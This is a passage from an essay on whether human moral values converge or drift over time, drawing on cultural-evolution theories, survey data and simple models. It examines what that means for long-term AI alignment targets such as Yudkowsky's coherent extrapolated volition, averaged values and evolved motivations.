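The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, give a related account of inclusive morality, which grants moral standing to people outside one's own group. They call it a luxury good because it becomes widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which humans evolved. For our ancestors, strangers could bring disease or violence. Mistaking a dangerous stranger for a harmless one could be fatal, while the opposite mistake meant only a missed chance to cooperate. Evolution therefore left people ready to treat outsiders as threats when they see signs of danger.

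This account explains why moral progress and safety might go together, but it also implies that the progress is reversible. We should expect inclusive attitudes to erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people believe they have. Buchanan and Powell describe how leaders can create that belief. In Nazi Germany, a manual told teachers to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. Propaganda compared Jews to bacilli and rats, which aroused fear of disease and removed the sympathy people feel for fellow humans.

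False beliefs of this kind can become true because people act on them. A group that wrongly expects an attack may arm itself or strike first, and when its neighbours respond in kind, the threat becomes real. In the model, this feedback produces two equilibria, one trusting and one hostile, and a frightening rumour could tip a society from one to the other. But Buchanan and Powell point out that propagandists would not need to call people vermin unless most of their audience already thought that human beings deserved some consideration.

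Buchanan and Powell do not claim to have proved their theory. It allows for both progress and regress, so one can fit almost any history to it after the fact. A fair test would measure how threatened people felt before their attitudes to outsiders changed.

### Convergence on moral truth

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) proposes a target that does not depend on conditions. As a moral realist, he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, and that people can sometimes recognise them by careful reflection. He argues that societies are becoming more liberal because liberalism is correct. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion.

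Huemer gives three reasons to think that moral change is not a random walk. The abolition of slavery and judicial torture, votes for women and the decline in glorifying war all fit one coherent outlook. The movement has kept the same direction for centuries, and it has reached nearly every society. He compares ethics with science, where early cultures also disagreed. Medieval doctors blamed disease on an imbalance of four bodily fluids, and ancient Egyptians had a story in which Sky and Moisture were the Earth's parents. People across the world gave up such beliefs once they encountered better theories and the evidence for them.

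Huemer also rejects explanations based on security. Aristocrats were rich and safe by the standards of their time, yet they oppressed everyone else. This is a good objection to the idea that personal comfort makes people liberal, but a weaker one to Inglehart's theory, which concerns whole societies. He replies that humans could not have evolved a special response to prosperous societies, because until recently there were hardly any. But people may not need a special response, since everyone has less reason to demand obedience and fear outsiders when neighbours are no longer competing for scarce food.

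Huemer's three reasons count against pure drift, but they are much weaker evidence for moral truth, because the changes did not happen independently. Influence and pressure can spread a moral view around the world even if it is false. Campaigners against slavery and racism shared arguments and often members, and independence movements learned from one another. Powerful countries also pressed their laws on weaker ones, as Britain did when its navy suppressed the Atlantic slave trade.

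Surveys show attitudes moving the other way on some issues, though Huemer finds it hard to think of any. Support for equal rights for immigrants has fallen in many countries, and Akaliyski and colleagues found declining support for women's equality in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Islamic countries of North Africa. These declines cover decades rather than centuries, so they do not refute a long trend, but they do suggest that listing only its successes makes the trend look smoother than it is.

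Huemer says that liberalisation has accelerated over the last two centuries, but with a fixed target and a constant k, change should slow down as values approach the target, because the same share of a shrinking gap closes each decade. He could answer that schooling and better communication have raised k. Even so, we cannot tell from the record how much of the gap remains, and Huemer says that we may still lack a great deal of moral knowledge.

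### Hanson's case for drift

In *Our Big Oops*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver can see the bends and turn the wheel in time. The road is the range of norms with which a culture can survive, and the steering is natural selection among cultures. The table gives his reasons for thinking the steering has failed, with details from an interview, Nothing Human's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*.

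| | Around 1700 | Today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people | One or two hundred national cultures and a single world elite |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often destroyed cultures with harmful norms | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in fertility take centuries to act |
| Conditions | World population doubled about every 1,000 years | The world economy doubles in less than 20 years |
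| New norms | Slow changes that people hardly noticed | Activists and youth movements try to change norms |

Suppose a village in 1700 adopted a marriage rule that left it with too few children or too little food. Its neighbours, who had kept the old rule, would soon take over its land. If the whole world adopts the same rule, no neighbours with the old rule are left to take over. A rich society can also live with a harmful norm for generations before anyone notices the damage. Meanwhile, conditions now change faster, so norms need more correction.

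Hanson thinks activists make the problem worse because they choose causes for reasons that have little to do with a culture's survival. He dates deliberate cultural change to around 1900, when secondary schools began to bring teenagers together and youth movements appeared. By his count, the young win at least three-quarters of their cultural conflicts with the old.

Hanson worries about drift only in norms that individuals cannot easily change alone, such as how long people should study before they marry and have children. Technology and business methods still improve quickly, because a company can try out new software by itself and others can copy it if it works.

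In the model's terms, θ is now whatever would help a culture last. Variety and selection raise k, changing conditions raise c, and activism adds noise. The economy grows roughly 50 times as fast as it did in 1700. If θ also moved 50 times as fast, the lag c/k would be 50 times as large with k unchanged, and larger still if k had fallen. But economic growth is a crude proxy for c, and nobody has measured k. Hanson's best evidence is low birth rates. He also mentions mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation, but their connection with weak selection is much less clear.

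A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that biologists use "drift" for change without a direction, while the changes Hanson describes mostly go one way. The reader suggested that selection was acting on two levels at once. For example, putting a career before children can win people status and imitators even if it shrinks their society. Another reader thought some norms had changed for good reasons, since contraception makes it reasonable to worry less about chastity.

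Hanson accepts part of this, saying in *Our Big Oops* that drift includes both unpredictable wandering and a predictable return to human nature. He suggests that farming cultures trained people out of foragers' habits, and that people are returning to them now that selection has relaxed. They travel more, have more leisure and democracy, and work, fight and pray less. But a predictable return is a pull towards a target, with k above 0. If Hanson is right about foragers, the values of rich societies have an equilibrium that evolved motivations help to set, though the population may keep shrinking at that equilibrium.

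Values have grown further apart between countries since the early 1980s, although Hanson's argument might suggest they would become more uniform. He calls the divergence "mildly good news" in *World Value Drift* but thinks there is still far too little variety. The new differences seem to have little to do with fertility, and he expects ordinary people elsewhere eventually to follow their elites, who are closer to the Western trend. The surveys cannot settle this, because they cover only 40 of the 300 years he discusses and do not separate elites from everyone else. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out that elite cultures have fragmented before, as when printing and Protestantism divided a fairly uniform Catholic Europe.

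A norm is "maladaptive" if it makes a culture or family line less likely to last, which is different from being wrong. A society that refused to conquer its neighbours might disappear because of its decency. Hanson answers that people who want anything for their distant descendants must first want to have descendants. That gives them a reason to care about adaptation but does not make every adaptive norm good.

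*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks who drift is a problem for, since selection would be working as it should if high-fertility religious groups such as the Amish replaced liberal societies. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that would then be lost. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds this circular, because Hanson wants to protect some values from natural selection while blaming weak selection for drift. The two positions are compatible if someone can combine the values they care about with norms that let a culture survive, as Hanson recommends. But he is then defending particular values, with natural selection only as a means of preserving them.

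### Births and persuasion

Hanson thinks differences in fertility are the main selection pressure still acting on cultures. These differences already affect world averages. Akaliyski and colleagues found that support for women's equality rose by more than 10 points out of 100 in the average country between 1995 and 2022. For the average adult in the world, it rose only from 52.7 to 55.2, partly because populations grew fastest where support was low. If each country had kept its 1995 share of the world's adults, the figure would have reached 57.0, so uneven population growth cancelled about two-fifths of the rise.

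Whether births eventually decide a society's values depends on how many children keep their parents' views. Suppose that traditional couples have three children each and liberal couples two, that everyone marries within their own group, and that a fraction r of traditional children become liberal while nobody moves the other way. The ratio of traditional to liberal people then settles at

(1.5(1 − r) − 1) / 1.5r.

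If a tenth of the children of traditional parents leave the tradition, traditional people settle at 70% of the population. If a fifth leave, they settle at 40%, and if a third or more leave, they eventually disappear despite their larger families. Persuasion and births can therefore balance at an equilibrium, but modest changes in r, the share who leave, shift that equilibrium substantially.

In more detailed models too, the outcome depends crucially on how values spread. The review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes work by Kolk and colleagues in which children inherit their parents' preferences about family size. If they copy those preferences faithfully, the preference for large families inevitably takes over. If children can pick up other preferences, small families can last, as long as new ways of life that favour them keep appearing. In another model, a preference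 for contraception spreads even against strong natural selection if people learn a lot from their peers and do not conform too closely to the old norm.

Ideas can also lose support without their holders dying out. As one of Hanson's readers remarked, slavery went out of fashion although few people died in the process. The American Civil War is a large exception, but Britain and Brazil abolished slavery without a comparable war. Liberal views on the family have also spread in the United States even though conservatives have more children, as Vogl and Freese found.

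This makes forecasts based on birth rates alone unreliable. Hanson notes that the Amish now number about 400,000 and double every 20 years. At that rate they would number about 410 million in 200 years and pass eight billion in a little under 300. He describes such projections as naive, though more likely than any other specific scenario. They assume that nearly all Amish children will stay Amish and that families will remain large as the group grows from a small minority into most of humanity.

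Fertility may not favour a single set of values either. Fieder and Huber (2018), in *Political Attitude and Fertility*, analysed 152,380 people in the World Values Survey who had finished, or almost finished, having children. People at both political extremes had more children than those in the middle, especially on the right. Selection of this kind would spread opinion out. But the pattern varied between countries, so it probably hasn't pushed the world steadily in any direction.

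### Competition between groups

Groups can also compete by outproducing, defeating or impressing one another. If conformity keeps each group near its own equilibrium, competition can select among these equilibria. Hanson suggests that liberal institutions spread partly this way. The most successful societies of the last few centuries were liberal, and others copied them for fear of falling behind.

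On this account, liberal values are stable only while they help societies succeed. Hanson expects them to lose ground if falling populations stop innovation, though he accepts that sufficiently cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going. A society's success also depends on how its competitors behave. A trusting society may prosper among other trusting societies but suffer among raiders, so competition need not lead every society to the same values.

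### What would tell the models apart?

The most direct test is to follow a society after a shock and estimate k from how fast the gap closes. British approval of same-sex relations fell in the 1980s, recovered, and then rose far above its old level. That looks more like a return to a moving target than to a fixed one, although a random walk can also fall and recover.

Comparing many similar societies would also help, because the differences between them keep growing in a random walk but level off under a constant pull. Suppose a group of societies start out alike and each receives its own shocks of 0.1 standard deviations a decade. After 40 years, the typical spread between them would be 0.20 if k is 0 and 0.15 if k is 0.2. Worldwide surveys have run for about that long, which is too short to distinguish the two cases, because a random walk with slightly smaller shocks would also produce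 a spread of 0.15. After 200 years, the spreads would be 0.45 and 0.17.

To test whether security determines the equilibrium that values approach, researchers would have to measure security independently of values and check that values follow it both when it rises and when it falls. Huemer's theory predicts that societies will become more liberal even where they have little contact with liberal powers and nothing to gain from copying them. Such societies are now rare, so this is hard to test. If a brief event made the values of two societies diverge permanently, even though their conditions were otherwise alike, that would be evidence for several equilibria.

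A plateau in the polls cannot decide between the models, because at least four processes produce one.

| Cause of the plateau | What else researchers should find |
| --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | Approval returns to the same level after a shock |
| Ceiling | People who already approve come to approve more strongly |
| Opposing trends | Approval moves one way within cohorts and the other way through replacement |
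| Pause | Change resumes once some temporary obstacle has gone |

Approval in polls can level off while opinions keep changing, because a percentage cannot pass 100. Akaliyski and colleagues cite polls in which American approval of a married woman working, if her husband could support her, rose from 18% in 1936 to 86% in 1985, which left room for a further rise of at most 14 points. If individual opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations adds about four points when approval stands at 50%, but only one point at 95%.

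American support for same-sex marriage stopped rising near 70%, which is too low for this effect alone to explain the plateau. Opposing trends are a more plausible explanation, since a small decline in support within cohorts could have cancelled the gain from younger cohorts replacing older ones. The slight fall since then could be noise around an equilibrium, movement towards an equilibrium that has shifted, or a temporary interruption of the rise. These possibilities imply different poll results in the 2030s, but they fit the polls up to 2026 about equally well.

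## What happens to extrapolated volition if values keep changing?

An AI that acted on extrapolated volition would try to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, so it would not need to predict opinion polls in the 2030s. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this goal for a very powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* because he did not want programmers to write their own morality into it. But if values keep changing, the result may depend on when the AI starts and how far it extrapolates.

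### From a decision to a volition

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and decides to take that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. To find someone's volition, an AI needs a procedure that takes a model of their mind and works out what an improved version of that person would choose. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "dynamic".

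CEV applies such a procedure to all of humanity. It works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster includes thinking better, so a person's clumsy plan is replaced by the simple one they would have found after another week of thought.

To explain the third condition, Yudkowsky supposes that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. The AI would leave the murder out of Fred's volition because the person Fred wants to become would be horrified by it. The condition about growing up together requires the AI to model how people influence one another, since nobody develops in isolation.

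The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes support one another. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this is not a simple majority vote. People's wishes about the extrapolation itself also count. If Fred would not want one of his desires to influence the result, the AI should ignore that desire.

Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

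- Spread is unpredictability. If the AI can say only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would refuse the banana when he got it and complain when he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. At short distance he would readily agree. At medium distance he would need a long education, after which the result would seem obvious. At long distance he could not understand it at all.

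### Safeguards for moral change

Yudkowsky expected morality to keep changing. He notes that Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus within living memory, and asks which ordinary practices of today people will later see as crimes. His suggestions include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. An AI with a fixed list of principles would miss whatever its programmers had missed, but under CEV, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now".

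Yudkowsky argues that the AI should leave options open where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made. If people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable ("spread") or contradictory ("muddle"), it should leave the question pending, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. He accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent. He would let programmers try a few reasonable versions of the procedure, but not keep adjusting it until it produced an answer they liked.

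Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for extrapolated people to prevent something than to demand it. If our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, that is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecake, but not to fill people's lives with it today. Later in the same essay, he had second thoughts about his rules on agreement, because people might be unable to correct the programmers' first mistakes if every large change needed broad agreement.

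CEV is also only an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that may rewrite or replace itself. Its main task is to determine what humanity would want to put in its place, which might be a constitution, another kind of AI or no AI at all. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would give people time to grow up and that their direct votes would gradually take over. CEV would therefore not simply freeze the values of the year somebody switched it on, though that year might still affect where the process leads.

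### People of 1800 and people of 2000

A later description of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says that the AI would do what "currently existing humans" would want under better conditions. That group changes over time, and Americans of 1800, given more knowledge and time to think, might not have wanted the same things as Americans of 2000.

Yudkowsky compares 1800 with 2000 while discussing whether anyone should check the AI's plans before it acts. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it, and then asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He writes that people from 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000. Even most abolitionists, he says, would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led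 there.

A judge from 1800 might therefore have stopped changes that most Americans now consider moral progress. But the judge would also have been horrified by a future that had gone badly wrong, so a first reaction does little to distinguish progress from disaster. Yudkowsky's idea of distance suggests a better test of whether the judge would accept the outcome after years of study and argument. This test works only if the study does not amount to indoctrination.

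The comparison does not show whether the starting date matters. War, migration, invention and the replacement of everyone alive in 1800 produced the America of 2000, and nobody knows whether the people of 1800 would have chosen anything like it on reflection.

*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* considers what would have happened if the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago, and recommends leaving the future to a process that allows moral growth. The example is a strong argument against fixing Roman values as they were, but it is less clear what would have happened if the Romans had extrapolated their volition instead. Starting that early might have done no lasting harm if reflection would have led them to give up slavery and gladiator fights, but the date would have mattered a great deal if reflection would only have made their support for slavery more consistent.

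### One destination, several or none

The date could matter over much shorter periods too. Yudkowsky dated the ideas in his essay to May 2004, when Gallup found that 42% of Americans supported same-sex marriage. In May 2026, 65% did. If an AI started from one of these figures and modelled rounds of reflection, each perhaps a year of study and discussion, much would depend on whether opinion has an attractor, a position towards which reflection pulls it. The same is true of cultural change.

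Suppose first that there is one attractor, at 80% support, and each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The 23-point difference between the two starting dates then shrinks to 2.5 points after 10 rounds and 0.3 points after 20, so the starting date matters only if the AI stops early.

Suppose support for same-sex marriage has two attractors, so that it moves toward 10% if it starts below half and toward 90% if it starts above half. An AI that started extrapolating in 2004 would conclude that most Americans would oppose same-sex marriage on reflection, while one that started in 2026 would conclude that most would support it.

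If there is no attractor, the result depends on where the AI stops. For example, support might rise by one point each round or wander at random. The table compares the possibilities.

| How reflection changes opinion | Result from 42% (2004) | Result from 65% (2026) | Does the AI find much spread? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attractor at 80%, after many rounds | 80% | 80% | No |
| Attractors at 10% and 90%, after many rounds | 10% | 90% | No |
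| Steady rise, stopped after 10 rounds | 52% | 75% | No |
| Steady rise, stopped after 20 rounds | 62% | 85% | No |
| Random wandering, after many rounds | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Yes |

The last column shows a weakness in CEV's safeguards. Spread measures how uncertain the AI is about where its own starting population would end up, not whether a different population would have ended up somewhere else. With two attractors, an AI in 2004 and an AI in 2026 could each be confident in a different answer, and neither would have a reason to shut down. A steady trend would not give the AI a reason to shut down either, although distance would increase as the AI extrapolated further.

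To detect the problem, the AI would have to extrapolate several starting populations and compare the results. It could not do this well for the population of 1800, because it would need detailed models of people who left at most some letters and diaries. Comparing living groups that disagree is a partial substitute. For example, young and old Americans still disagree widely about same-sex marriage. If the AI extrapolated the two groups separately and they reached the same view, that would be some evidence of a single attractor.

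Yudkowsky says there could be several endpoints, though he considers different definitions of volition rather than different dates. He writes that different reasonable definitions "may fall into different self-consistent attractors", or may all lead to essentially the same place. This does not worry him much, provided that every endpoint is a good place to live. But people may disagree about which endpoints are good. For example, a supporter of same-sex marriage would probably not accept the 10% endpoint just because it was consistent by its own standards.

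If CEV worked as Yudkowsky hoped, later extrapolations could correct some effects of an early start. People would go on learning and making decisions, and their extrapolated volition would change with them. The starting date would matter most for early actions that nobody could undo. For example, Yudkowsky thinks the first extrapolation might impose permanent rules on all its successors to protect basic rights.

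### Predicting history and idealising people

An AI could forecast what people in 2200 will value, or work out what people alive today would value if they reflected well. When a reader asked whether coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would extend historical trends, Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind a detailed model of each person's mind. The AI would give the modelled person new knowledge, let them think for a year, or see what they believed after growing up for another fifty years.

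Much of the change that surveys record is irrelevant to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), because cohort replacement and differences in family size can move the average without anyone reflecting on their values. Changes that come from hearing better arguments are more relevant, because the AI would model how people respond to arguments.

People's values can keep changing throughout history even if they would converge on reflection. For example, wars and economic booms might keep changing how much obedience parents demand, even though all parents would agree on reflection that children should obey as far as their safety requires. Conversely, a dictatorship could keep public morality constant for centuries by punishing dissent, although its citizens would have developed very different views if they had been free to think and talk.

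Phil Goetz's claim that moral change shows no tendency towards equilibrium is a weaker objection to CEV than it first appears, because it is mainly about history. But past moral change came partly from argument, so a long record with no sign of values settling would be modest evidence that they do not settle under reflection either. CEV also has to include some social processes, because the AI has to model people growing up together.

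### How far ahead could an AI see?

Predicting how billions of people would influence one another may be impossible for more than a short time. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny errors grow until they ruin a forecast. Culture may be chaotic too, since a chance meeting or a popular book can start a movement. While an error is small, it grows roughly as

error after t years = ε × e^(t/τ),

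where ε is the initial error and τ, the Lyapunov time, is the time in which an error grows about 2.7-fold. The forecast stays within an acceptable error Δ for

T = τ × ln(Δ/ε).

Suppose τ is 10 years, the AI starts with an error of 0.1 percentage points, and it can tolerate an error of 10 points. Its forecast is then useful for about 46 years. If it measures the starting point a thousand times more accurately, the forecast is useful for about 115 years. Large improvements in data therefore add relatively little time.

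Nobody has measured τ for moral opinion or shown that opinion is chaotic in this strict sense. Strimling and colleagues' forecasts, however, had errors of about five points when looking only three to eight years ahead, which gives some idea of the difficulty. A powerful AI might do far better, but people's views also depend on future inventions and ideas, and an AI that could predict an idea in full detail would already have had it. The AI's own actions would also change people. Yudkowsky admitted he was still looking for a way to stop the extrapolation from depending endlessly on its own result.

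Yudkowsky replies to worries about prediction that CEV needs only the predictable parts. The AI might be unable to predict what any one person would decide, yet be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. Similarly, climate scientists can predict that July will be warmer than January without being able to predict whether it will rain in London on a particular day in 2050. Yudkowsky thinks such predictions might be enough for what he calls emergency first aid.

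How well this works depends on whether people's unpredictable changes of mind cancel out. If each of N people has a probability p of agreeing, and chance influences give any two people's answers a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the share who agree is

√[p(1 − p) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)].

If eight billion people decide independently, each with a probability p of 0.8 of making a given choice, the uncertainty in the share who make it is less than a thousandth of a percentage point. But people copy one another and hear the same speeches, so their decisions are correlated. If the correlation ρ between any two people's decisions is only 0.01, the standard deviation is 4 points however large the population is, and the 99% range runs from about 70% to 90%. Yudkowsky's range of 78% to 82% would require ρ to be below about 0.0004.

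His reply is therefore most convincing where agreement would be overwhelming. In Arbital's example, nearly all humans, after any amount of reflection, might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips. An uncertainty of 10 points would hardly matter there. It would matter much more for moral discoveries that take generations of argument. An AI implementing CEV needs to anticipate those discoveries to avoid repeating something like slavery, but it might miss them if it could predict only a few decades ahead.

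Chaotic changes in values would make coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) less useful as a guide to moral growth. They would not by themselves make it dangerous, since the AI is supposed to leave options open when it cannot predict what people would want. The danger would come from an AI that underestimated its own errors and so acted confidently on a bad forecast.

### Would reflective people agree?

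Even a perfect prediction would give the AI little to act on if people would disagree after reflecting. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect agreement. Some disputes rest on factual mistakes, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks that hatreds tend to cancel out, since Catholics and Protestants who hate each other make opposite demands. He expects goodwill to add up because people who wish everyone well, as Gandhi did, want compatible things.

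Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is more pessimistic. It points out that people with different values now agree on the worth of many things, such as health, because they are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may disappear once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. Someone who values only pleasure might then want a life of unvarying bliss, while someone who values satisfied preferences might see almost no value in such a life.

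People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who start at the same spot. After 10 metres they are still close together, whichever way they went, but after 100 miles they may be far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers in the same direction. If some arguments are strong enough to persuade almost everyone, people who start with very different values could still come to agree.

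Whether such a pull exists depends partly on whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, reflection might lead people to them, although Forethought warns that people might dislike what they found and refuse to act on it. Forethought sees little reason to expect close agreement if there are no such truths. Two people could both decide that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are best, or which kinds of mind should have them.

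Forethought takes seriously the possibility that humans, aliens and AIs would all converge under good conditions, and also that hardly anyone would. It thinks convergence among humans but not with aliens is less likely. If aliens would reach our conclusions, people in 1800 presumably would too, so the date we extrapolate from would not matter. If even people alive today would not agree, there may be little coherent volition to extrapolate from any date.

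This pessimism applies only partly to CEV, because Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold. Two people with very different ideas of a perfect galaxy can still agree to prevent a plague, and CEV could act on that kind of agreement, although it would not be enough to design the distant future.

Philosophers have also simulated reflection with computer agents that try to bring their judgements and principles into reflective equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, had ten agents consider cases one at a time. When an agent's intuition about a case conflicted with its rule, it could change the rule, apply it more or less strictly, drop the intuition or postpone the case. Agents that began with different rules ended, on average, in nearly ten different equilibria. Even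 agents that began with the same rule often diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions.

Freivogel found more agreement in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023). His agents started with commitments about up to seven sentences and looked for a simple theory that fitted them, revising both as they went. Of the 13,621 starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 77% led to only one. But when two agents with different starting points each had a single possible endpoint, they shared it in only 27% of cases.

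Reflection still narrowed the possibilities greatly. In a typical set of arguments, 870 starting points led to 22 endpoints. The share of pairs whose commitments were consistent with each other rose from 7% before reflection to 31% after it. But for every sentence, some endpoint included it and another included its denial.

The results differ partly because Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents could never reverse a verdict on a case, so early choices had lasting effects. Freivogel's agents could revise any commitment, and they preferred simple theories. People with more knowledge and better memories would probably be more like Freivogel's agents. Neither simulation let agents persuade one another, which is one way Yudkowsky expects people to reach agreement. The percentages can't be applied to real people, but the simulations show that differences in starting points can survive careful reflection.

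### Choosing how to reflect

It is also unclear what counts as reflecting well. Imagine a woman who values both her village's traditions and her own independence. In one extrapolation she spends ten years in a convent, then reads liberal philosophy and finds it shallow. In another she reads the philosophy first and then finds the convent stifling. Both versions of her end up with the same information and experiences but want different lives, and it is not obvious which version's wishes are her true volition.

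The AI cannot settle this by asking each version whether she reflected well, because both would probably say yes. A person brainwashed by a cult might also say that the cult had opened their eyes. Yudkowsky recognizes that it would be circular to define wisdom as whatever a wiser person would call wisdom. He proposes starting with simpler improvements, such as more knowledge, then asking the improved person what wisdom is, and repeating the process. This avoids the circularity, but somebody still has to choose the first improvements and their order, and those choices may determine the endpoint.

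The choice could instead follow people's present wishes about how to reflect, as CEV partly does. But those wishes may conflict, and some people may not have any. Forethought suspects that many people would accept only reflection that protected beliefs they already held, such as the teachings of their religion. A Roman might have insisted that his extrapolated self remain loyal to Rome. The more the AI respects such conditions, the more of the starting date's morality will survive the extrapolation. If it overrides them, it imposes somebody else's idea of good reflection.

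An AI could avoid choosing a single best way to reflect by acting only where many reasonable ways of reflecting agree. Both versions of the woman would presumably refuse to be tortured, whatever they thought of the convent. This approach fits Yudkowsky's idea that extrapolated people should find it easier to forbid things than to demand them. It would leave open many questions about what the future should contain.

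People who still disagreed could also compromise. In one of Forethought's examples, a group with conventional ideals gets the Milky Way and a group that wants as much total happiness as possible gets the other reachable galaxies, so each gets nearly everything it wants. Threats could ruin such a bargain, and it is harder to reach when both groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes. It would also depend on the starting date, because only groups that existed then could take part.

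## What could a lasting target be anchored to instead?

Extrapolated volition starts from what people want when someone switches the AI on, so the date may affect the result. For a target meant to last for centuries, the main alternatives to the values of a chosen date are an average over many years or generations, the motivations that humans inherit, and a procedure that lets later people revise the target. The first two change less than the values of any one date. The options also differ in how precise they are, whose values they favour and whether anyone could correct a mistake.

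### Fixing a date or taking an average

The values people hold on a single date are the easiest to measure. To learn what people valued in 2026, an AI could draw on surveys, laws and an enormous amount of writing. Its findings would still depend on how people were asked, since the order of Gallup's questions may have changed reported support for same-sex marriage by ten points. The findings would also be little help with choices that few people in 2026 have thought about, such as whether a digital copy of a person should get a vote.

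A bigger problem is that any date is arbitrary, and the AI would treat every later change of view as a mistake. If British designers had chosen 1987, when approval of same-sex relations was at its lowest, the AI would have kept following that year's public opinion long after most people had come to approve.

A target based on average opinion over several decades depends less on the exact date chosen than one based on opinion at a single moment. If approval rises steadily from 27% to 71% over 26 years, the average for the period is 49%, the level reached 13 years before the end. A scandal that lowers approval by 10 points for one year lowers the 26-year average by about 0.4 points. But the average eventually follows any lasting change, including one that propaganda produced.

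*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a similar proposal for individuals by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. He argues that people whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. For a whole society, somebody would have to set the weights, and including future values would require the kind of forecast that makes extrapolated volition so difficult.

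The average could instead cover everyone who has ever lived. Demographers estimate that to be roughly 117 billion people, of whom about 7% are alive today. Most of the others left no record of their views, and many died too young to have formed views at all. Such an average would stop the present generation from favouring itself, but it would give great weight to societies that accepted slavery.

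### The case for evolved motivations

Roger Dearnaley, a scientist and engineer, proposes another anchor in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*. An AI that is trying to learn human values needs a definition of them, and he thinks CEV is too vague to serve as one. He would define human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have, which scientists can study without first settling disputes in moral philosophy.

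Nearly everyone has these motivations, so they don't favour any one culture or generation, and natural selection changes them only slowly. Evolutionary theory can also help explain why some wants mislead people in modern conditions, such as the love of sugar, which can contribute to diabetes.

Dearnaley accepts that evolved moral intuitions give only a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes but not others. Suppose an AI compares human extinction (A), a free society that puts individual rights first (B), and a free society that puts group cohesion first (C). Almost everyone would rank B and C above A, but people disagree about which of those two is better. One utility function might give A, B and C the values 0, 1 and 2, and another might give them 0, 2 and 1. Both are compatible with the intuitions humans share. The AI should reject a function that gives A the highest value, because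 it contradicts those intuitions.

The definition is clearer than our current knowledge of what it covers. Dearnaley says many current hypotheses in evolutionary psychology are plausible stories that are hard to test, and that AIs would have to nearly complete the field.

### Where inherited motives fall short

Humans also inherit aggression and favouritism towards their own group. A reader of Dearnaley's essay objected that ambition and dominance are human values too, and that a target based on evolution would encourage tribalism. Dearnaley replied that in a world with nuclear weapons, people should treat the whole species as their tribe. This is sensible, but it relies on reasoning about modern conditions rather than on an inherited motive. If Buchanan and Powell are right, people inherit a readiness to see strangers as threats.

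Dearnaley would count only the values that the great majority of people share. This rule would exclude rare dispositions, but favouritism towards one's own group would probably qualify, since it seems about as widespread as sympathy. The rule would also leave most moral disputes unresolved, including the one between Australians and Pakistanis over obedience in children.

An AI could also satisfy simple inherited drives with substitutes. For example, a flattering chatbot could give someone the feeling of approval without any friends. To decide whether this is good enough, people have to say what they value about friendship, and their genes do not determine the answer.

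People may also reject an inherited motive on reflection, as dieters do when they try to resist sugar. Dearnaley says that if an evolved motive is seriously harmful in modern conditions and has no easy fix, the AI should extrapolate people's wishes much as CEV does. It should also imagine those people as "more evolved", but extrapolate only so far. His proposal therefore still relies on a version of CEV in some of the hardest cases. Evolved motivations seem more useful for ruling out terrible outcomes than for choosing among acceptable ones.

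### A procedure for revision

Designers could instead specify how people may change the target and leave its content to them. Constitutions already work this way, and their history shows that it matters which provisions are put beyond amendment. The U.S. Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. In March 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have barred later amendments from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865, after years of civil war, the country abolished slavery through the ordinary amendment procedure.

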